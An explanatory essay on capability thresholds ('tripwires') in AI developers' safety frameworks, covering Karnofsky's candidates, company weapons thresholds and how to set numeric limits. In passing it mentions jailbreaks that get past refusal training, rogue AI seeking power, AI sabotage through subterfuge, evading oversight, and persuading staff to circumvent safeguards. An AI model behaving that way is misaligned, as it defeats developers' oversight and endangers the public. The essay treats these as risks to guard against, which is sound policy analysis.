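# Tripwire capabilities in AI safety frameworks: setting thresholds and numbers for if-then commitments

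## What an if-then commitment is and what a tripwire does in it

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer, or a rule that a regulator imposes on one, that ties protections to what an AI model can do. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place or delay release or further development. Capability X is the tripwire. Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most advanced models have published such commitments, under titles like "Responsible Scaling Policy" or "Preparedness Framework". Different companies call a tripwire a capability threshold, a Critical Capability Level, or a High or Critical level.

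### One commitment, taken apart

Holden Karnofsky worked through a complete example in September 2024, in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The danger he starts from is an amateur who makes a chemical or biological weapon with a model's help. Some such weapons, on his account, need only a modest budget and no materials that are especially hard to get. What keeps the number of makers low is expertise: few people have it, and very few of those would want to use it this way. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress, would remove that limit for anyone with access to it. (Experts disagree about how feasible biological weapons are for a lone actor, as Karnofsky notes, and tight controls on DNA synthesis might stop the amateur anyway.)

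The tripwire that follows from that story is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky roughly describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He suggests that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. He sets no number for "catastrophically damaging", but uses the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a point of reference.

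The "then" half of the commitment sets out the mitigations, or protections. If a model has the capability, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model where a terrorist is highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone with suitable computers can run. Either protection does little without the other. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around this training with "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead the model to answer anyway. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, even if they hold up well in the official product.

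A commitment also needs a test, because nobody can determine a model's capabilities by inspecting its weights. The ideal test would recruit capable amateurs, give half of them the model, tell all of them to build and release the weapon, and compare the results. That test is impossible to run, so real tests approximate it. The more expensive ones use harmless stand-in organisms, and the cheapest are written questions about biology. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to give amateurs much useful help, but a model that can answer them may still be of little help. Protections can therefore start when test results suggest that a model is near the tripwire, which leaves a buffer in case the tests have missed something.

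The last part is the delay clause. If the developer cannot provide the protections, it does not release the model or even store it, which in practice probably means stopping development when the warning signs appear. Without this clause, the rest is only a statement of good intentions. Some companies have worded it more firmly than others. In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols".

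### Why make the promise conditional

People who think about AI risk disagree widely about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, or whether they will. A rule requiring strict safeguards on every large model today would make sense mainly to those who expect the danger soon. People with different forecasts can agree to an if-then commitment because it requires strong protections only if the capabilities appear. Someone who expects models to give expert-level weapons advice next year would expect the protections to begin then, while someone who thinks they never will would expect the company to run some tests and otherwise continue as before.

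*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) makes the same case for government policy. If requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches capability milestones, they tighten when progress is fast and relax when it is slow, so legislators can adopt them without first agreeing on how quickly AI will advance.

If-then commitments also limit costs. Until a model reaches the tripwire, the developer pays for little besides testing. This matters because strong security is expensive and delaying a model also delays any benefits it would bring. Karnofsky extends the point to open models, whose weights anyone can download and whose safeguards any downloader can remove. People have argued for years over whether open release is good or bad. An if-then commitment lets them argue about the narrower question of which capabilities would make it unacceptable.

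The commitment also helps companies plan. A company that expects its models to reach the tripwire in two years has two years to build defences against jailbreaks and theft, and some of those defences need research that nobody has done yet. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic credited its policy with forcing it to hire heavily for security, red teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system's defences) and other teams that its next level of protections depended on. The commitment gives test designers a target, and it lets regulators see, before they write any rules into law, which ones companies can carry out.

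If-then commitments probably produce less agreement than it first appears. The parties no longer need to agree on a date, but they still have to agree on where to set the tripwire and whether a given model has crossed it. Karnofsky concedes that evaluators will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely, and that people who think the danger is huge and close may find the framework too lax for that reason. People who doubt that anyone can usefully weigh a technology's harms and benefits in advance have no more reason to sign a conditional promise than an unconditional one. The framework also suits sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up over many small incidents, where it may be wiser to watch and react.

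*Taking control* (2023), a paper on extinction risks from advanced AI, objects more harshly to the first company policies. It argues that when the risk is extinction, a plan that waits for the risk to materialise before anyone intervenes defeats itself. This seems half right. A tripwire is a capability, and tests can find a capability before anyone has used it to do harm. The buffer moves the trigger earlier still. But this reply works only if the tests are good enough and the protections are ready in time.

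The same paper makes a stronger case about enforcement. Nothing compelled a company to keep its promise, and the policies let it set the promise aside if it feared what its competitors were doing. Karnofsky defends such escape clauses, arguing that careful developers would otherwise lose the race to careless ones. But he too thinks voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low, and in the long run he wants regulation and probably international coordination.

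### From the first company policies to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. A week later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described the general approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted each developer to specify what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions continuing would be too dangerous. METR already expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on the major companies to lay out "if-then" commitments as a stopgap until regulation was complete.

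OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Karnofsky's primer compares the three policies as they stood in mid-2024:

| Company and document | Name for the tripwire | What reaching it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | Capability thresholds, each leading to a higher "AI Safety Level" | Stricter security and misuse safeguards at each level; a pause or delay if the company cannot meet them |
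| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, beta version (December 2023) | "High" and "Critical" levels in four risk categories | No deployment of a model still above "medium" after mitigations; no further development of one still above "high" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | Critical Capability Levels | Security and deployment measures that the company chooses case by case |

The idea spread beyond these three in May 2024, when 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, stating the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. At the same meeting, 27 nations made a smaller commitment,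 to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By late 2025, 20 companies had signed the company commitments, but eight of them had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The early policies named tripwires without explaining how the companies had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024) tried to start providing that explanation in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by Carnegie in December, which proposes criteria for choosing tripwires and six candidates. He paired the candidates with outlines of "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could in principle run and base key decisions on, though they would be difficult and costly. He presents the proposal as a sketch and its numbers as illustrations to adjust.

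Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure, through his spouse, to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also worked with METR in 2023 on defining responsible scaling policies and making the public case for them. AI companies can accept a framework that lets them keep building until a model nears a threshold, so his judgement that this is a sensible compromise deserves more caution than his definitions, which anyone can check.

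By 2026 if-then commitments had become standard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, describes them as a key part of the frameworks that companies publish, and counts 12 companies that issued or updated such a framework in 2025. In 2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to the weapons tripwire. In 2025, however, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning tests, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. Adding safeguards before a crossing is confirmed is the purpose of a buffer. It is harder to say whether the companies fully kept their promises, because outside assessments are few and no standard external audit exists.

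### Tripwires, risk thresholds and compute thresholds

The Seoul commitments let companies define their thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, and the terms have been imprecise from the start. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability levels "risk thresholds". In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish the kinds of threshold by what each measures and which decisions it can support.

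A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Developers can forecast and measure compute early, which is a great advantage. But although more compute usually makes a model more capable, the total doesn't show which capabilities the model will have. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination, never to decide whether a model can be released.

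A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An equivalent for AI might be that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

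A threshold stated as an amount of harm is closer to what people care about. It also uses the same units, such as deaths or dollars, for cyberattacks and pathogens, so a company can avoid guarding more heavily against a small danger than a large one. But harm depends on how many people would try to cause it, how able they are and how well society has prepared, and nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. A company that must stay under a number also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

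A tripwire, or capability threshold, falls between the two. Karnofsky's weapons example shows how it differs from a risk threshold, even though the example includes a probability. His 10 percent is the chance that an amateur who tries with the model's help will succeed. If 20 people a year tried, two would be expected to succeed, and if nobody tried, nobody would. The risk therefore depends on how many people try, even when the model's capability stays the same, and a laboratory study can measure only the capability.

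Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds and tripwires together. A company first decides how much risk it would accept. It then maps the paths from a model's capabilities to harm and sets its tripwire at the level of capability where the risk would exceed that limit without protections. Day-to-day decisions rest mainly on the tripwire. The risk threshold helps the company place the tripwire but doesn't determine it, because risk estimates are so poor. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. This can set a tripwire too low, because other barriers may stop the harm. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks still typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold, so most published tripwires rest on a view of acceptable risk that the company has never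 quantified.

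## Choosing the dangerous capability and describing it

AI models could help people do harm in many ways, but most of these would make poor tripwires. In his December 2024 paper, Karnofsky proposed five criteria for choosing tripwires. A tripwire capability should have a plausible threat model behind it. It should require protections that are hard to build, and the potential damage without them should be very high. Test designers should be able to work out a limit eval from the capability's description. Finally, the capability should have some chance of emerging fairly soon.

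### Five criteria for a tripwire

A threat model describes who would use an AI model to cause harm, by what steps, and how much harm they would cause. Karnofsky judges whether a threat model is plausible by asking whether society would face additional risk if a company released the AI model widely with no special protections. People who build threat models for AI try to ground them in history, for example by studying past catastrophes and estimating how the risk would change if many more people could cause one. Most of Karnofsky's candidate tripwire capabilities had been the subject of some exploratory work of this kind, but none of that work had led to an in-depth public report when he wrote.

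The criterion about protections leaves out dangers that are easy to prevent, because a developer can adopt a quick, cheap protection as soon as the danger seems even somewhat plausible, without needing a trigger. If-then commitments are for protections that are expensive or slow to build, such as reliable defences against jailbreaks and theft of the weights. Karnofsky also includes assurance against "rogue" AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes. All of these problems were still unsolved in 2024.

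Damage does most of the sorting. In principle, protections should prevent more expected damage than they cost, and the cost includes the benefits that people lose while a developer delays or restricts a model. If the protections lower the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, the catastrophe would do damage D, and the protections cost C, they are worth having when

Δp × D > C.

Nobody can fill in those numbers with confidence, so Karnofsky uses a rougher screen. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe that costs society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one that costs more than $10 billion. The formula shows why a smaller catastrophe needs a higher probability to qualify. Suppose protections and delay cost $1 billion. Against a $100 billion catastrophe, they pay for themselves if they lower its probability by one percentage point. Against a $10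 billion catastrophe, they have to lower it by ten points, which is possible only if the probability was at least 10% to begin with.

Fraud is Karnofsky's example of a harm that fails this criterion. A model could plausibly be very useful for committing fraud at scale. But early incidents might lead banks and other institutions to spend more on detection, using the same sort of AI that the fraudsters use, and this could greatly reduce the potential for fraud before the losses grew too large. The criterion concerns the damage that remains after society has reacted. A pandemic is different because a single release could do enormous harm before anyone had time to respond. The argument about fraud depends on a guess about how quickly banks would move, and it shows only that a promise to halt development is probably the wrong tool for dealing with fraud, not that fraud is unimportant.

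The criterion about wording exists because someone has to turn the tripwire into a test. A model that passes the limit eval may still lack the capability, since success under controlled conditions is not the same as raising the risk in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on it. The limit eval also lets a team use tests that are easier to run, as long as it can argue that a model must pass them before it could pass the limit eval. Failing such a test is then evidence that the model is below the tripwire.

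Early arrival is the hardest criterion to apply, because it requires a forecast. Karnofsky mostly limits himself to abilities that some humans already have. He imagines an AI with the skills of a particular kind of expert, and asks what would follow if many users could each run copies of it. He assumes it works like a remote employee, so it can write code and use the internet but can't spy in person. For the few capabilities that go far beyond human experts, he expresses the capability as a quantity and sketches how to measure it. He also leaves out a capability if another on the list would give early warning of it.

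OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four months after Karnofsky's paper, also lists five criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Net new" means that nobody could already cause the outcome at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. "Instantaneous or irremediable" means that people would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. This makes the reasoning about fraud an explicit rule. Both lists cover plausibility, severity and testing, but OpenAI's has no criterion for how hard the protections are to build or how soon the capability might arrive. OpenAI also sets a higher threshold for severity, at the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A likely $10 billion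 catastrophe with few casualties would be borderline under Karnofsky's criteria but far below OpenAI's threshold.

### The six candidates

Karnofsky found his candidates by talking to company teams that work on tripwires, people at the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, and specialists who advise on tests of dangerous capabilities. He and his collaborators then roughly estimated the damage from each threat, with and without strong protections, and redrafted the wording several times. All six candidates fall into four domains that, as far as he knew, every major effort of this kind already used: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy. His list looks a lot like the companies' lists, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both drew on some of the same people.

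| Capability | Threat | Why the damage could be high | Karnofsky's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a nonexpert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | A model replaces a scarce expert adviser, so far more people could make basic weapons | Covid-19 cost trillions of dollars in lost output | Finds trillions of dollars or more plausible, but notes that controls on materials and DNA synthesis might reduce the risk |
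| Raising moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of top experts | More countries develop advanced weapons in secret, with a higher risk of war or accidental release | An engineered weapon could do more damage than a natural pandemic | Thinks the damage could be significantly higher than in the row above |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Coordinated attacks on power and water plants, and large-scale theft of secrets, including model weights | Past breaches did serious harm that is hard to express in dollars | Finds heavy protections at least plausibly justified, but the case is "probably not as strong" as for some other risks |
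| Dramatically faster discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities | Attackers get more usable flaws than defenders can patch | One attack in 2017, NotPetya, cost an estimated $10 billion; annual damage could reach tens of billions | The same reservation as in the row above |
| Much more cost-effective professional persuasion | Wealthy actors, or those willing to break usage rules, gain an advantage in elections | Manipulation could undermine the legitimacy of democratic elections | Finds the harm hard to quantify but "at least plausibly sufficient" |
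| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Progress outruns preparation, which could bring other dangerous capabilities, rogue AI and sudden shifts in power | Some people think the stakes include extinction | Calls the risks "speculative and highly debatable" |

The argument from potential damage is strongest for the two weapons candidates, but it supports biological weapons better than chemical ones. The estimate of trillions in damage assumes a pandemic, and chemical agents don't spread from person to person. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because of the higher potential severity, and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category.

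Karnofsky doubts the cyber candidates for several reasons. Defenders can use the same models to find and patch flaws. Many years pass without a hugely damaging attack, and damages seemed to him to be trending downward. An attacker also needs much more than a vulnerability to do serious harm. This is close to the argument that ruled out fraud. He keeps the candidates anyway, because defenders might take time to catch up and the damage in the meantime could be large. His doubts are about the damage, not the timing. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that its model Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

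Persuasion fits the criteria least well, mainly because it isn't clear what the "then" part should be. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies prohibited political persuasion when Karnofsky wrote, so if a model became very good at it, the main beneficiaries might be people willing to break the rules or steal the weights. He thinks the best response in some cases would be to let everyone use the model for persuasion rather than restrict it, but that could make it easier to convert wealth into political power. He also values the tripwire as a warning of more extreme abilities, such as an AI that could talk a company's employees into circumventing its safeguards.

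Companies have reached different conclusions about whether to track persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023 included it as a risk category, but it isn't among the three categories that OpenAI has tracked since April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still has critical levels for "harmful manipulation".

Karnofsky also mentions other capabilities that might deserve tripwires, but doesn't discuss them in detail. A model could help a terrorist choose a better overall strategy without giving laboratory advice. Specialised biological design tools could assist weapons developers in ways that a chatbot does not. Automated research in robotics or surveillance might be dangerous, and so might general skill at planning, coordinating with other AIs and evading oversight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since covered a version of this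 last capability, with a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have enough capacity for "subterfuge" to plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences.

### The parts of a description

A tripwire about misuse describes the capability in four parts: the actor who gets the help, the baseline that the help improves on, the amount of help, and the outcome. In an experiment that tests for the capability, the actor determines whom the researchers recruit, the baseline determines what the control group can use, and the outcome determines the task. The amount of help determines what result would count as crossing the tripwire. If the description leaves out a part, whoever designs the test has to make it up.

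Karnofsky's tripwire for basic weapons specifies the amateur's education, money, time and expertise, each of which affects the result. Someone with enough money or time can hire an expert or become one, so allowing a lot of either makes the model's contribution look smaller. Education affects how many people the description covers and how well they would do without the model. If the actor were a doctoral student in microbiology, a model might raise the success rate a lot, but in a much smaller group of people.

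This tripwire compares the model with a human expert, because the model has to advise the amateur as effectively as the expert would. It also compares amateurs who use the model with the control group in the ideal experiment, which shows how many amateurs would succeed with search engines and textbooks but without the model.

The amount of help is "a substantial chance of succeeding". This is a level of success, not an increase in it, so testers need the control group to show that the model is responsible. The outcome includes both producing and releasing the weapon. A model that can help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it doesn't provide the whole capability, and a test that covers only laboratory work couldn't distinguish it from a model that can help with both.

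The tripwire for advanced weapons concerns a different actor, a state programme with moderate resources. A model crosses it if its help would let several such programmes match what a well-funded team of leading experts could do in 2023, from developing a weapon of mass destruction to deploying it. The standard is fixed at 2023 because top experts will use AI too, and a standard based on their current abilities would rise with every new model. The tripwire specifies several programmes because part of the danger is that many nations might acquire such weapons in secret. Working with an AI could be easier and less risky for them than recruiting a leading scientist into a covert project.

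The appropriate test depends on the actor. For advanced weapons, Karnofsky would recruit people who resemble the staff of second-tier programmes and give them safe tasks that ordinarily take top-tier expertise. He cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent. To assess the risk of nuclear proliferation, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in the US asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon, with basic support but no classified information. The experiment had a defined actor, baseline and task. The protections needed also depend on the actor, because safeguards that stop an amateur might not stop a government-backed jailbreak attempt or theft.

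### How companies have worded their weapons thresholds

Karnofsky quotes three early company tripwires as examples of wording that leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The table divides these tripwires, and thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic have in force in late 2026, into the same four parts. Anthropic has one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1, and another for novel ones, which it calls CB-2. "None given" means the threshold's own wording contains no baseline.

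| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with what | How much help | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course; or an expert | None given | "meaningfully improved assistance"; for the expert, "enables" | Create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat; for the expert, a novel one |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anyone, with non-state attackers as the first concern | The search engines and textbooks of the day | "substantially increase the risk" | Cause catastrophic harm deliberately |
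| Google DeepMind, 2024 | "a non-expert" | "other means" | "significantly enabling" | Develop known biological threats that could cause severe harm |
| OpenAI, High, since April 2025 | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical, since April 2025 | An expert; or nobody, if the model works alone with tools and equipment | None given | "enable"; or the model does all the work | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat |
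| Anthropic, CB-1, 2026 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | None given | "significantly help" | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2, 2026 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute" for scarce world-leading expertise | Design and deploy novel weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19 or more |

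The early wordings worked well enough while models were weak. A model that couldn't answer basic biology questions was below the tripwire on almost any reading, so nobody had to decide exactly what "significantly" meant. Karnofsky expected this to stop working as models improved, because easy tests would no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous, and the designers of harder tests would have to choose among different readings of the same sentence.

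The clearest improvement since then is in the baselines. If the baseline is whatever people can use today, each new model is compared with the previous one. Ten successive models could each help an amateur slightly more than the last and together make the amateur competent, without any one of them adding a significant amount. "Compared to other means" has a related problem if the other means include a rival's model with few safeguards. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-2 avoid this by tying the baseline to a specific year. Google DeepMind still considers what other public models can do, but later, when it decides whether the risk that remains after mitigations is acceptable. That seems better, because the company can admit that its model has the capability and then argue separately about how much difference a release would make.

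OpenAI's 2023 sentence covered either a beginner with an introductory course or an expert who develops something new. The 2025 version separates them, putting the novice in High and the expert in Critical. A High model needs strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical one requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its example of a highly dangerous threat is a novel agent comparable to those in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control, which combine high mortality with easy transmission. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a separate list of capabilities that it researches but does not track as closely.

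OpenAI still used these thresholds in September 2026, when it applied the framework to Astra. But the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had already reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

Anthropic has changed its wording more often. Its 2023 version was closer to a risk threshold than to a tripwire, because it described an increase in the risk of catastrophe rather than something a model can do. The test in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the October 2024 revision, was whether a model could "meaningfully assist" with such weapons. In March 2025, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes.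 Karnofsky had proposed a tripwire involving the same actor three months earlier.

The current CB-2 specifies yet another actor, a team that Anthropic describes as realistic for a real-world threat, with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates of leading international programmes. With the model, this team could take a novel weapon from design through dissemination without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, as it would otherwise have to. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests that "a small number" means hundreds. This threshold is much easier to test than "substantially uplift", because researchers could check whether the team's results with the model match those of a team that has such a specialist.

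CB-2 got this more precise wording in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic regards the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision. That is debatable, because a model could help such a team and still might not meet the new definition. For example, it might save the team a year of work without replacing the specialist, or replace the specialist in design but not in dissemination. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about, and a threshold that any useful scientific assistant crosses would be a poor guide to weapons risk. But readers who care about partial help have reason to see the new wording as a higher threshold.

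CB-1 remains the looser of the two because "significantly help" has neither a number nor a baseline. Its actor is fairly clear, though, and its outcome includes obtaining and deploying a weapon, which OpenAI's High level leaves out, as well as making one. That vagueness in "significantly help" may matter less than it would have in 2023, because Anthropic already has protections for this threat, known as ASL-3, and plans to keep them at least as strong. A tripwire's exact position matters most to a company that has not yet put the protections in place.

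Google DeepMind starts with threat modelling, analysing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. It then defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause harm through one of those paths. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. With two tiers, people who disagree about whether a model's help is enough for severe harm may still agree that it has reached the lower level and needs some protection. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tier but found that the company still relied on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

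### A borderline model

OpenAI had to apply the word "meaningfully" to a real case when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety document for the launch, says the company did not have definitive evidence that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI still treated the launch as High as a precaution and activated the safeguards for that level.

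In a case like this, the tests may have been too easy, or too unlike real laboratory work, to show what a novice could do with the model. Better tests would reduce that doubt. But even with perfect information about what novices can do with the model, people could still disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help.

Suppose researchers ran an ideal trial with a harmless stand-in for a weapon (these figures are invented too). Of 100 novices with the tools of 2021, two complete the task. Of 100 similar novices who also have the model, six do. One reader points out that the model has tripled the success rate. If the number of people who attempt an attack stays the same, the expected number of successful attacks also triples, which seems meaningful. Another reader points out that 94 of the 100 failed even with the model's help, and a tool that fails almost everyone who uses it hardly "enables"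 novices to do anything. Both readers have the arithmetic right, so a larger trial would make the success rates more reliable but wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same complaint about the High level in OpenAI's 2025 revision. It says it isn't clear whether the capability means enabling 0.01 percent of novices or 100 percent of them, a 10,000-fold difference.

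The choice of baseline can widen the gap. If the control group in the invented trial had used last year's chatbots, perhaps five of its members would have succeeded, and the new model's six successes would look like almost no improvement. OpenAI's wording rules out that comparison by specifying the tools of 2021, but Anthropic's wording for CB-1 does not rule it out. The description of the outcome can also change. OpenAI's framework refers to creating "known biological or chemical threats", while its ChatGPT agent document refers to creating "severe biological harm", and a novice could manage the first without managing the second.

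There is a reasonable case for keeping the description somewhat vague. Nobody knows in advance exactly how a model will turn out to be dangerous, and a precise description can miss a route to harm that its writers didn't foresee. Anthropic argues that it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It prefers to stay flexible and require a strong argument for safety. It also concedes that people may then disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

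OpenAI's response to its borderline model shows another way to handle a vague word, which is to treat the threshold as crossed when in doubt. This works when the protections are not too burdensome for the company. OpenAI could still sell ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards, so it gave up relatively little by reading "meaningfully" broadly. At the Critical level, a broad reading could mean halting development, and the company would have a strong incentive to read the words narrowly. Karnofsky's tripwire also contains a vague word, "substantial", but he gives an example figure for it, a chance of success above 10 percent. If both readers of the invented trial had accepted that figure beforehand, they would have to agree that a model with six successes in 100 falls short.

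## Setting the number

Some tripwires need no figure for the capability itself, because the model can be compared with people. If the capability is advising an amateur as well as an expert would, researchers can give some amateurs the model and others a human expert, then compare how far each group gets. Karnofsky suggests studying amateurs with human advisers partly because the results would be a benchmark for later models. Such a tripwire still contains numbers, like the amateur's $50,000 and six months, but they describe the person and the task.

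One of Karnofsky's candidate tripwires is an AI that dramatically accelerates the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities, or of exploits (working attacks that use them). No human team works at the speed he has in mind, so evaluators can't set the threshold by comparing the model with one. A model could make vulnerability researchers 20 percent faster or 20 times faster, and people will disagree about where in that range "dramatically" begins. His tripwires for persuasion and for the pace of AI research use the same word and have the same problem.

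Karnofsky says that fully specifying a tripwire will sometimes require specific numbers. He generally puts illustrative figures in footnotes rather than in the tripwire itself. The notes to his December 2024 paper give figures for vulnerability discovery, persuasion and AI research, along with details for the weapons and cyber operations tripwires. He offers them as examples that an actor could use as they are or adjust to its own risk tolerance and goals. METR takes a similar approach in its template for smaller developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, where many of the details are "illustrative or placeholders".

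That is reasonable for a sketch, but it leaves the hardest choice to whoever adopts the tripwire. A company that copies Karnofsky's sentence without the note has a threshold defined only by an adverb, with no number attached. A company that copies the figure too may end up with a number that doesn't match the risk it is willing to accept.

### What the number has to fix

A usable threshold specifies what to count, what baseline to compare it with, what multiple of that baseline crosses the threshold, and how long the increase must last. A promise to act when "AI makes vulnerability discovery five times faster" specifies only the multiple.

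Whether a tripwire is triggered can depend on what it counts. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines 177,104 vulnerabilities that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. Attackers exploited only about 1 percent of them within two or three months of publication. If a model doubled the total by finding flaws that no attacker would bother to use, the harm would stay the same. If a different model added only 1,771 flaws, all of which attackers soon exploited, the total would rise by 1 percent, but the number exploited early would roughly double. A tripwire that counts every flaw would be triggered by the first model but not by the second, which does more harm.

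Karnofsky avoids part of this problem by limiting his tripwire to "high-value" vulnerabilities, but someone has to define "high-value" before the counting starts. Counting only the vulnerabilities that attackers use would be closer to measuring harm, but those figures arrive months late, depend on what attackers and defenders happen to do, and aren't available for a model that hasn't been released. The practical choice is probably to count vulnerabilities that meet a technical standard of severity, then use later data on attacks to check whether the standard worked.

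A count also needs a clear explanation of what it includes. On Shostack + Friends Blog, a security blog, the author asked whether Anthropic's model Mythos had found all 2,100 vulnerabilities cited in a company announcement or whether some were already known and unpatched, and what fraction of the model's finds the 2,100 represented. Without answers, a reader can't turn the figure into a rate or compare it with an earlier one.

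The choice of baseline can change a multiple even more than the choice of what to measure. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports how long attackers took to exploit vulnerabilities, grouped by the year each became public. In a European database, the average fell from 3.9 years for the 2018 group to 5 days for the 2026 group, a multiple of about 280. In a second dataset, which dates exploitation from the first public sign of a working exploit, the average fell from 2.3 years to about 3 hours over the same period, a multiple of roughly 6,700. But this second average had already dropped to a month during 2025, and measured from that point the multiple is about 240.

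Some of the fall also comes from when the data were collected. On 1 July 2026, a vulnerability from 2026 could have gone at most six months before it was exploited, while one from 2018 could have gone eight years. Slower exploits of recent vulnerabilities haven't happened yet, and their absence makes the recent average look shorter. A tripwire based on these averages would need to count exploits over the same length of time for each group of vulnerabilities.

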